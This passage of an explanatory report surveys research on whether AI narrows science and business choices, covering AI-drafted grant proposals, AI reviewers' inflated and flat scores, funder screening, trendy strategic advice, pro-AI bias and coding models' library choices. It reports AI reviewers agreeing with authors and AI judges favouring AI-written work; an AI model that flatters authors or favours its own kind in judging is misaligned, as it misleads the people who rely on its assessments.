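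Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is plausible, but the reviewers labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, so the blinding only partly worked. Reviewers can also underrate an idea because it is unfamiliar, and nobody carried out these ideas.

The more useful result for a scientist looking for a topic concerns range. In the area of automated research, Zhong and colleagues had agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash write as many proposals as there were human papers, 1,136. The human papers dealt with 200 different tasks. The agents' coverage depended heavily on their instructions:

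| What the agents received | Different tasks covered |
|---|---|
| Only a description of the area | 36 |
| A list of the most common topics and how crowded each one was | 39 |
| An assigned topic | 125 |
| An assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals | 192 |

An open question such as "what should I work on?" seems to produce a narrow set of answers, and telling the model which topics are crowded barely helps. A scientist who arrives with a topic gets much more varied proposals. Even then, no set of proposals was quite as varied in its ideas as the human papers, although those from K2 Horizon, one of the six models, came fairly close. Most of the six were small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

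### Do AI-assisted proposals resemble what funders already support?

The studies so far gave models an artificial task. Grant proposals show what happens when scientists use models in their own work, but funders normally keep rejected proposals confidential. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) covers every proposal, including rejected ones, that two large American research universities sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2021 to 2025. There were about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. The study also analyzes the public abstracts of all awards that the two agencies made in that period, about 57,000 at NSF and 74,000 at NIH.

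To detect AI writing, they took 6,000 abstracts per agency from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3.5 reduced each one to bullet points and wrote it out again in full. Some words, such as "crucial", became much more common in the process. For any later text, Qian and colleagues could then estimate the share of AI-modified sentences, α, that best explains the words in it:

mix of words in the text = (1 − α) × human mix + α × AI mix

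Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in a batch of proposals, the best estimate of α, the share of AI sentences, from that word alone is 25%. The full method combines evidence from many words. The estimates were flat until late 2022 and then rose steeply. Individual grants from 2023 onward split into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one centered on an α of roughly 10% to 15%.

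Qian and colleagues measured how distinctive a proposal was by its average semantic distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. They converted this distance into a percentile, so a proposal at the 90th percentile is further from recently funded work than 90% of that year's grants at the agency.

Proposals with more AI involvement tended to be less distinctive in all four datasets. Among the public awards, those with high AI involvement (the 75th percentile) ranked lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (the 25th), by about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. Nobody would notice a difference that small in a single proposal, but it could matter across tens of thousands of awards.

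Scientists who lean on AI may have worked on mainstream topics all along, so Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's proposals only with that investigator's other proposals, adjusting for the year, the field and the amount of money. For example, if a biologist wrote one proposal with a lot of AI help and another with little, they checked which was closer to recently funded work. Lasting differences between people, such as talent or taste in topics, cannot produce the result.

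Another possibility is that AI only makes proposals sound alike, as GPT-4o's explanations did in Dong and Yakura's experiment. GPT-3.5's rewrites of the 2021 abstracts help test this, because they described the same science in different words. On average, the rewrites were almost exactly as far from previously funded grants as the originals were, so polishing alone probably doesn't explain the fall. However, the test covered only rewording. A scientist might ask a chatbot to make a proposal more appealing to reviewers, which could change the project's emphasis as well as its prose.

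The result is still a correlation. Scientists may write their boldest proposals themselves and let a chatbot draft the routine ones, which would create the same pattern within each investigator's proposals even if AI never changed an idea. The measure also detects only wording, so it misses anyone who took an idea from a chatbot and wrote it up in their own words. And the finding depends somewhat on the detector. When Qian and colleagues rebuilt it with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite instead of GPT-3.5, the link to distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suspect that this later model poorly matches the tools people used in 2023, and versions built with Claude and Llama gave results broadly similar to the original.

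Proposals with more AI involvement differed no more from the investigator's own recent proposals than those with less, so scientists were apparently not abandoning their line of research for a more fashionable one. If AI does have an effect, it seems more to nudge scientists toward the version of a project that most resembles previously funded proposals.

### Does the closer fit pay off?

AI may draw scientists toward established topics at NIH, where Qian and colleagues found that going from low to high AI involvement was associated with about a 4 percentage point higher chance of funding. They found no link at NSF. The NIH link is statistically significant only when they compare proposals from the same investigator, so the estimate depends on people who submitted several proposals. In simpler analyses, the link is small and not significant.

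NIH awards with high AI involvement also led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more papers in the top 5% by citations. This is weak evidence about breakthroughs, because the estimate for highly cited papers was positive but imprecise and covers only the first year or two after each award. Among NSF awards, AI involvement was not linked to the number of papers. Qian and colleagues contrast these modest results with the sharp rise in output reported in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), which analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They suggest that AI speeds up writing more than it speeds up research.

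In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian speculates that NIH reviewers may prefer these proposals because review norms reward "incremental, executable projects" and AI drafting helps a proposal fit the template. If so, the chatbot would be giving good advice to a scientist who wants a grant, even if it made the agency's portfolio more conventional. Part of the pull toward established work would then come from the funder.

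### Has science as a whole become narrower?

The study most often cited for this claim, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), is mainly about a different kind of AI from AI advisers. It examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, of which a language model identified 310,957 as using AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than those who did not.

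Hao and colleagues used semantic distance to measure the range of topics that a sample of papers covers, and found that it was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without much contact.

The most common methods in these papers include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that analyze images. These tools don't advise scientists on what to study. Language models are among the 15 most common methods, but Hao and colleagues describe their results for the years since 2023 as preliminary. Their approach would also miss a chemist who asked ChatGPT for a project idea and never mentioned it.

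The availability of data seems to narrow the research in this case. AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI its researchers used. A scientist who has learned to train neural networks will look for a problem with a big dataset, and questions about rare events or origins often lack one.

If that explanation is right, an AI tool that supplies missing data should have the opposite effect. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is such a tool. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was already known with proteins that had no structural information before AlphaFold. Basic research on the second group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the first, so here AI moved scientists toward neglected topics.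 Early drug development has not shown a similar shift so far.

Individual papers that use AI can also look original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analyzed 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024. Papers that used AI were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for citing unusual combinations of journals. The difference was 19 points for papers that applied an existing AI tool, but these papers were only about 2 points more likely to introduce a new phrase that later authors picked up.

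This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues. A geologist who applies a neural network to earthquake records will cite machine-learning journals alongside geology journals, which can count as an unusual combination even if hundreds of others do the same. The novelty is mostly in the combination, much as it was in the models' own research ideas.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of whether language models in particular have narrowed research. It measured how much pairs of papers differ in vocabulary, using 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics stayed as diverse after 2022 as before. Computer science had been narrowing since 2015 as researchers converged on deep learning, and that trend slowed slightly after 2021.

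Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike, and at a faster rate after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licensing, data sharing and author contributions. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock terms, the trend looked much closer to the steady trends in physics and mathematics.

A small shift among AI users might not show up in these averages. Two randomly chosen papers share so little vocabulary that the measure is always near its maximum, so it is poorly suited to detecting something like a 5-point slip in a ranking. Projects funded in 2024 have also had little time to produce papers, so a change in what scientists propose may take several years to appear in what they publish.

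## Does AI mark down novel research when it reviews it?

Scientists also ask language models to comment on drafts, developers use them to rank machine-generated ideas, and a few funders use them to screen applications. The models rarely give novel work bad scores. They give nearly everything fairly good scores, and the small differences between scores match expert opinion poorly. An exceptional idea can therefore lose out to ordinary ones without getting a harsh review.

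### How people treat novel proposals

Human reviewers are the natural comparison for AI, and they also have biases. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real grant competition in medical research and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. Random assignment ruled out the possibility that the most novel proposals had been sent to the strictest reviewers, as an official might do in ordinary peer review.

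Human reviewers do respond to what a funder asks for, though. *Inside the Funding Process* (Kolarz and Machado, 2025) studied an Austrian Science Fund (FWF) program for paradigm-shifting research. A jury first assessed three-page outlines, mainly for novelty, and outside reviewers then assessed full proposals, mainly for scientific quality. Kolarz and Machado used GPT-4 to estimate how many words of each review dealt with each criterion. Reviewers wrote significantly more about novelty in the first stage and significantly more about scientific quality in the second.

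Reviewers also often disagree with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 British grant proposals and their scores. The average correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An AI reviewer can therefore often disagree with an expert and still be no worse than a second expert.

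### Do AI reviewers overlook novelty?

Machado (2026), in *Scientometrics*, compared human and AI selection of 139 Austrian research proposals. Human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not.

This seems to show that people do better than AI, and to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, but the two studies define novelty differently. Boudreau and colleagues calculated it from how unusual a proposal's combination of medical keywords was. Machado used human ratings, and people who like a proposal may be more willing to call it novel.

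The sample is also small. With 139 proposals, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.17 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a mild preference for novelty in GPT-4o. The result is a reason to doubt that GPT-4o rewards original proposals, but not to think that it marks them down, since a model can ignore novelty without penalizing it.

In *Mind the Blind Spots*, Shin and colleagues (2025) sorted the strengths and weaknesses in human and AI reviews of computer science papers into topics such as validity, clarity and novelty. When the models criticized a paper, they focused on technical validity and largely overlooked novelty.

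The effect on original work could go either way, though this finding is often taken as bad news for it. A reviewer who never discusses novelty gives an original paper no credit for it, but also never criticizes a derivative paper for lacking it.

The neglect may be fairly easy to change. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of the field, reproduces Shin and colleagues' scores for how much each model's spread of attention differed from the experts', where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.082, while a version trained further on reviews scored 0.022, although that version did slightly worse on another measure of agreement.

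An older study found a similar pattern in GPT-4. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023) compared the model's comments with human reviews of 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 from a machine-learning conference. GPT-4 raised about as many of a human reviewer's points as a second human did, but it tended to suggest experiments on more datasets, and its criticism of methods often lacked depth. Suggesting more datasets is reasonable in an established area, but in a new area they may not exist yet, so these comments could most disadvantage the first researchers to work there.

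### Is AI too generous?

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews from five automated systems. Human reviewers called the work novel in 62% of their statements about novelty. The share was 83% for a system called SEA, which Phan and colleagues attribute to a tendency to agree with authors. Another system, DeepReview, called the work novel in only 41% of such statements and was unclear in 35%. So not all AI reviewers are too ready to endorse novelty, and developers' choices seem to matter a lot.

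These shares are rough, because researchers audited the statements the software had labeled as claims about novelty and confirmed only 42% of them. Most of the rest weren't judgments of novelty.

An AI system can rate novelty generously and still be thorough in finding faults. Reviewer2, one of the five systems, found 64% of the known serious flaws in a paper, compared with 31% for human reviews. But human reviewers found more serious flaws in papers that the conferences later rejected than in those they accepted, while the AI systems showed no significant difference. This comparison favors the humans, because their reviews helped decide which papers were accepted, but it still suggests that the AI systems treated strong and weak papers much the same.

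AI reviews of grant proposals show the same flatness in their scores. In the largest of the four British funding rounds that Thelwall and colleagues studied, human reviewers gave an average of 4.09 on a six-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that can run on a funder's own computers, gave an average of 4.86, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Part of the narrowness comes from averaging ten AI scores for each proposal, which smooths out random variation. With very few exceptions, the other models the researchers tested also gave higher scores than people did, and nearly all had a narrower spread.

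### What thousands of scientists made of AI hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI judgments about research. It started from 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed and the background to it, leaving out the preprint's own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses to solve the puzzle. The scientists who wrote each preprint received five of these hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them.

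In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After Bao and colleagues removed careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 people. They then asked three AI judges from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) to rate the same hypotheses with the same instructions.

The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, but the AI judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. None of the judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

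Bao and colleagues also gave the methods pairs of hypotheses and checked whether they could tell which one a scientist had rated more novel. Methods that scored each hypothesis separately did about as well as chance. AI judges that compared the two directly were right 53% to 61% of the time. Two independent reviewers of conference papers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science. So language models can learn something about experts' taste in ideas, even though off-the-shelf judges show little of it.

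The scientists were more willing to pursue a hypothesis if they thought it was probable, and probability counted about two and a half times as much as novelty. Bao and colleagues call this risk aversion, but novelty still raised willingness somewhat, and it is reasonable to prefer a hypothesis that is likely to be true when a failed experiment can take a year. A clearer sign of conservatism is that scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. Senior scientists were also less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, regardless of how good they thought the hypotheses were. All the participants knew that the ideas came from AI, which may have influenced their answers.

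### The ideas that models leave out

The same study found that the models rarely propose null hypotheses, by which Bao and colleagues mean bets that an expected effect is absent. For example, a researcher might predict that a popular supplement does nothing for memory. Researchers made such a bet in only 0.8% of the preprints, and every model made one much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where researchers had proposed a null, none of the models did.

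This matters for unconventional ideas because a null hypothesis often contradicts what a field believes. The most likely cause is that the published literature contains few null results for a model to learn from. Some authors may also have had early data that pointed to a null, which no model could have seen. But the gap remained when the models could search the web.

The share of medicine and social science abstracts with no null statement has risen since late 2022, after years of decline. Bao and colleagues consider AI a possible cause, but they don't know which authors used it. The abstracts also don't show whether a null statement was an original hypothesis or only a result.

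The 19 models without extended reasoning produced similar hypotheses, but those from the seven reasoning models were as varied overall as the authors' own. Chen and colleagues compared human and AI research ideas and found that switching on reasoning made two models' ideas narrower. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues counted the kinds of reason behind each idea, while Bao and colleagues measured how much hypotheses about the same puzzle differed in meaning. Reasoning models may therefore give varied answers to a given question but still propose a narrow range of questions.

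### AI judges prefer AI ideas

The AI judges in Bao and colleagues' study rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the study doesn't show whether they would have agreed with the AI judges.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, made that comparison with research questions. They gave models the papers that influenced a published computer science study and asked for five new questions. For 50 studies, two experts and two AI judges then each decided which was less obvious, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions or the one the study pursued. None of the four were told which question was which.

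| Judge | GPT-5.5's question wins | Authors' question wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts preferred the authors' questions to GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.5 entered its best question out of five. They said that many of the AI questions were phrased like research gaps but stayed too close to their source papers. The sample was small, with fifty comparisons and two experts who agreed with each other only 60% of the time, but the experts and the AI judges reached opposite verdicts. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the AI judges specifically whether a question was too tied to its source papers, their answers were closer to the experts' view.

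AI judges may prefer AI writing. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had people and AI systems write one-page plans for the same eight projects, 32 plans in all. Four human reviewers scored both kinds about the same, at roughly 3.5 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the AI-written plans about a point higher than the human ones. Novelty wasn't a scoring criterion, so the gap can't be entirely due to the AI judges finding the AI-written plans more original. If the same preference affects real competitions, applicants who draft proposals with AI would gain an advantage unrelated to their ideas.

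### How a generous judge can sink the best idea

A judge can be too generous on average and still harm exceptional work. In an invented example, six teams apply to a foundation that can fund two of them, and experts and an AI judge each score the proposals from 1 to 9.

| Proposal | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: a new explanation that contradicts the textbooks | 9 | 7.0 |
| B: a known treatment for a new group of patients | 7 | 7.2 |
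| C: a framework that combines two existing methods | 6 | 7.4 |
| D: an old question with a larger dataset | 5 | 7.1 |
| E: a slight variation on an earlier study | 3 | 6.8 |
| F: an experiment that cannot work | 2 | 6.6 |

The AI judge scores five of the six proposals higher than the experts do, and its average score is 7.0, compared with their 5.3. It gives A a good score but ranks it fourth. The experts would fund A and B, while the AI judge would fund C and B.

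Proposal A can lose when the AI judge's scores are close together and the small gaps between them depend on something other than merit, such as polish or a familiar structure. A narrow range of scores isn't enough on its own, because if the AI judge had ranked the proposals in the same order as the experts, A would have won even with a lead of a tenth of a point. The experts can see that A is far better than the rest, but the AI scores don't show that large lead.

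A fairly high correlation can hide errors at the top of a ranking. The two rankings in the table have a correlation of 0.6 because the AI judge is right about the two worst proposals. That is well above the average correlation of 0.26 that Thelwall and colleagues found between Gemma 3 27B's scores and the British reviewers' average scores. For someone with an unusual idea, the overall correlation matters less than how the judge ranks the best proposals.

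The harm also depends on how the foundation combines the scores. If it averages the experts' scores with the AI's, A still comes first with 8.0, because the AI's scores differ too little to change much. But Thelwall and colleagues treat AI scores as useful mainly for ranking, since the raw scores are too high. Averaging the two rankings instead is a sensible correction for inflated scores, but it gives the AI's small, unreliable preferences as much weight as the experts' large ones. B and C then each get an average rank of 2 and A gets 2.5, so A loses its grant.

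This also explains how Machado's result and Bao and colleagues' can both be true. A model could rate nearly every proposal as fairly novel and, for the same reason, be no more likely to choose the most novel ones.

### Does the wording of the question matter?

An AI's judgment of novelty can also depend on how someone asks for it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected highly rated machine-learning papers that reviewers had praised as original. They paired each paper with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced from only the name of the research area, and asked six models which idea was more novel. They assumed the published idea was more novel. As a check, a computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs, mostly ones the best AI judge had got wrong, and chose the published idea every time.

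One version of the prompt mentioned that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 gave different answers to the two versions on 55.8% of the pairs, and it was right less than half the time when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. When the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, so GPT-5.4 was an unreliable judge even if the professor and the reviewers were mistaken.

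Rewording the prompt also changed other AI judges' verdicts, but a rewording that helped one model could hurt another, so a prompt that works well now may not work with a later model. Having the models reason more made little difference.

Letting a judge read related papers brought only small and inconsistent gains, even though assessing novelty requires knowing what came before. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which related papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had agreed with human reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After it received papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This is the clearest example of AI marking down a novel idea, and the same objection could be made to most inventions. In another case, the related papers led the judge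 to call an unoriginal idea novel.

A scientist who asks a chatbot whether an idea is new should therefore give little weight to a single yes or no. The related papers the chatbot finds may be more useful, since the scientist can read them and decide.

### How funders use AI screening

Funders are turning to AI because they have too many applications. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants it awarded halved.

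The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona already uses AI to screen biomedical proposals (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*). The AI picks out the proposals that look weakest, and two human experts quickly review each one. The foundation rejects a proposal without the usual three detailed reviews only if both experts agree that it is weak.

Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the AI flagged 122 of 714 applications and the human reviewers reinstated 46. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent 638 to full review, where 34 won funding. It probably lost few good proposals this way. At that success rate, about four of the 76 would have won in full review, and probably fewer, since two people had also judged them weak.

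It is harder to say whether those few tend to be the unusual ones. The foundation trained its algorithms on past applications to recognize likely winners, so they could rate a proposal as unpromising if it is unlike anything the foundation has funded. The human check protects against this only if the two experts are open to unusual ideas, and Boudreau and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that they are.

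AI screening of grant proposals has already caused a public row in Britain. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* lists an article in *Science* about researchers' dismay at a funder that used "AI triage" to reject proposals. It also lists reports that the funder defended its data security and that a former head of UKRI warned against relying on AI in funding decisions.

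UKRI is funding research on this question. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month project that will test AI in roles including a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer and a specialist that scores originality.

The results so far offer modest support for using AI as a filter. Thelwall and colleagues estimate that if Gemma 3 27B picked the better of two proposals, its choice would match the human reviewers' average scores 57% to 61% of the time. The model saw only two sections of each application, and stronger models might do better. Thelwall and colleagues consider the AI scores too weak to replace experts on a final panel, and they worry that AI is less open than people to proposals about emerging problems, such as a new virus.

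Using several models might not add much protection. In Sandström and Thelwall's test on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994, the models' scores correlated on average at 0.34 with one another and 0.22 with the experts' scores. To some extent, then, the models' scores differ from the experts' in similar ways, so a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

A funder that wants unusual research can also rely less on scores. FWF's 1000 Ideas program gives small, short grants for risky projects, which FWF argues conventional programs would often weed out too early. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and the fund can choose partly at random. A random draw doesn't favor familiar proposals, though it also gives an exceptional proposal no better odds than the others in the draw.

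## Does AI recommend the popular option in business and everyday choices?

Funders use AI to choose among other people's ideas, but companies and individuals also use it to make their own decisions, such as which strategy to follow, which career to enter, which software to build on or which film to watch. Models tend to recommend the same few options. Many of these have only recently become fashionable, so this tendency sometimes helps a new or untested idea. Models favor popular options most strongly when they have no information about the person they are choosing for.

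### Fashionable strategies

In March 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina published a test of AI strategic advice in Harvard Business Review. They gave workplace dilemmas with two possible answers to seven models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok. In one, a company must decide whether to use technology to automate jobs or to augment them by helping workers do more. In another, it must choose between long-term and short-term growth. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports a total of 15,000 simulations.

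Levina writes in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* that the models chose the same trendy strategies almost regardless of context. They usually favored augmentation and the long term, and they treated commoditization as outdated. In commoditization, a company sells much the same product as its rivals and competes on price.

These are not especially cautious choices. Augmenting jobs means bringing in new technology, and planning for the long term can mean paying for projects that won't show results for a decade. AI advisers favor these over unfashionable strategies, such as selling a plain product cheaply, which is one of the oldest and best-tested ideas in business. The founder with the dental software might even get some encouragement from this preference, because payment by result would set the product apart from competitors sold by subscription.

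Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often did not change the preference. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options, which doesn't help a small company with money for only one project decide between them.

The uniform answers show that context had little effect on the models' advice, but the advice could still be right, since long-term thinking may suit most companies. A choice between two short labels also gives a model little information beyond how the labels sound, and a manager who pastes in three years of accounts might get a more specific answer. Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", so a company that would otherwise have hired one may lose little by using a model instead.

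The researchers attribute the preference to the training data, in which words like "augmentation" appear in positive contexts. This is plausible, but models like GPT-5 go through both pretraining and post-training, and their answers alone can't show which stage produced the preference. Asking a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions would be a better test.

### Advice about AI itself

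AI is one of the strongest fashions in business, so advice about it is a good test of whether models favor popular options. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI.

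AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it did, it was usually first. It was in nearly every list of startup ideas or fields of study, 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. No one knows what the right percentages would be, and Trabelsi and colleagues don't call this result a bias. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising options "right now" or similar, which invites answers that are currently in the news.

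They therefore turned to questions with recorded answers. They took 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs from US Department of Labor files, matched them by occupation, state, industry, year and wage level, and asked the models to estimate each salary. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

In 495 of the matched pairs, the researchers also swapped the job titles and left every other detail unchanged. The AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2% on average, but the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore overestimated salaries for AI-titled jobs by about 7% relative to the other jobs (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07).

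This may overstate the error, because the recorded figure is the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation, place and level of experience. Jobs matched on occupation, state and level will have similar prevailing wages almost automatically, even if employers pay AI specialists much more. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be accurate estimates of actual pay.

The third experiment doesn't have this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college program had awarded in a given year, and Trabelsi and colleagues compared the estimates with the actual counts. Relative to those counts, the estimates were 28% higher for AI programs than for similar programs in other areas of computing. The gap fell to about 15% when the models were given the previous year's count, but remained statistically significant. It was in the same direction for all 11 models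 in both the salary and the degree experiments.

So the models seem to overrate AI somewhat, and they certainly mention it often. This pushes people choosing what to study toward a popular field, but it could push people choosing what business to start toward something with very little evidence behind it. If a restaurant owner asks for growth ideas, the models may suggest a second location only after suggesting an AI ordering assistant that no restaurant has tried.

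Following fashion may also lead models to favor bold choices in personal advice. Trabelsi and colleagues cite *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), which found that models tend to put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection in everyday dilemmas. A model with those priorities might well encourage someone to leave a safe job.

The same bias could matter to an investor who uses a model to screen business plans. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't test business plans, but if the word "AI" inflates sales forecasts as it inflated salaries, a routine plan with an AI label could outrank an original one without it. As with grant screening, small differences between generous scores could decide who gets a meeting.

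### Which software do models build with?

Programming is an unusually clear test of whether AI recommends the popular option, because a model that writes code has to choose tools, and its choices are easy to count. Most programs rely on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or running a website. Programmers often ask for a result without naming a library, so the model chooses one and it becomes part of the program.

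In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models 525 small programming tasks and five larger projects, all in Python, and recorded which libraries the code used. In four areas, they compared the models' favorite library with a competitor that was gaining popularity faster on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code.

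| Task | Models' favorite | Faster-growing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Working with tables of data | pandas (2010): 58% | Polars (2020): 0% |
| Drawing charts | Matplotlib (2011): 57% | Plotly (2013): one task |
| Running a web server | Flask (2010): 88% | FastAPI (2018): 9% |
| Spreading work over many computers | Dask (2015): 52% | Ray (2016): 16% |

Newer options did lose out here. Polars does much the same job as pandas and its popularity was growing twice as fast, but no model ever used it. But age alone doesn't explain the pattern. Celery, which dates from 2009 and is older than Dask, appeared in only 0.4% of the programs written to spread work over many computers.

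An established library is often a sensible default because it has more documentation, more people who can fix problems and fewer surprises. Growth on GitHub measures enthusiasm and doesn't prove that the newer library is better. The stronger evidence that models put popularity ahead of fit comes from tasks that didn't need the popular library. In 305 of the tasks, the reference solution didn't use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but the models used it in 192 of them.

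Twist and colleagues also asked eight models to code five projects that programmers usually consider poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must react with almost no delay. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust, a newer language designed for speed and safety. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models used Python most often.

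When Twist and colleagues asked the same models which languages would suit these projects, Python did not rank highly, and some lists left it out. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model could therefore recommend C++ and then write the program in Python. Researchers who study only what models recommend would miss this mismatch, which matters more as people hand over whole tasks.

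Repetition of the most common option in the training data may also not fully explain why models choose Python so often. Python only became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. Twist and colleagues suspect that the models' developers gave Python extra weight in the training data or encouraged it in post-training.

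All eight models are now old, and several were small even for their time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably the most capable of them, chose FastAPI (48%) more often than Flask (39%), the established choice. Stronger models might therefore be less likely to choose the established option.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested three later models in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude work on a software project by itself. Across four sample projects, they made 2,430 requests that named no product, such as "i need a database, what should i use". Some familiar products won easily, including GitHub Actions, with 94% of the picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe, with 91% for payments. But Redux, an established tool for keeping track of data in web apps, was never the first choice in 88 picks. The models mentioned Redux 23 times but most often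 chose a rival called Zustand.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude Fable 5 a few months later. According to Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, the model picked Drizzle, a newer, lighter database tool, 13 times and the incumbent Prisma once in one type of project. It never picked LaunchDarkly, the best-known service for switching features on and off. It wrote the code itself instead of using an outside product in 21% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

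A recent model can therefore prefer a newer tool to the incumbent, but that doesn't make its advice varied. Fable 5 chose Stripe in all 21 payment picks and GitHub Actions in all 55 picks in its category, so a new payment company would have won none of those payment picks. Writing code from scratch isn't much of a departure from convention either, since all 16 caches (temporary data stores) that Fable 5 wrote came with a note naming Redis, the usual product, as the eventual replacement.

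These results need some caution. Amplifying sells similar tests to companies that want AI to choose their products, so it has a reason to make the choices sound important. A score of 13 to 1 comes from a handful of repeated questions about one sample project. Ong and Vikati also acknowledge that they can't tell whether AI chooses a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

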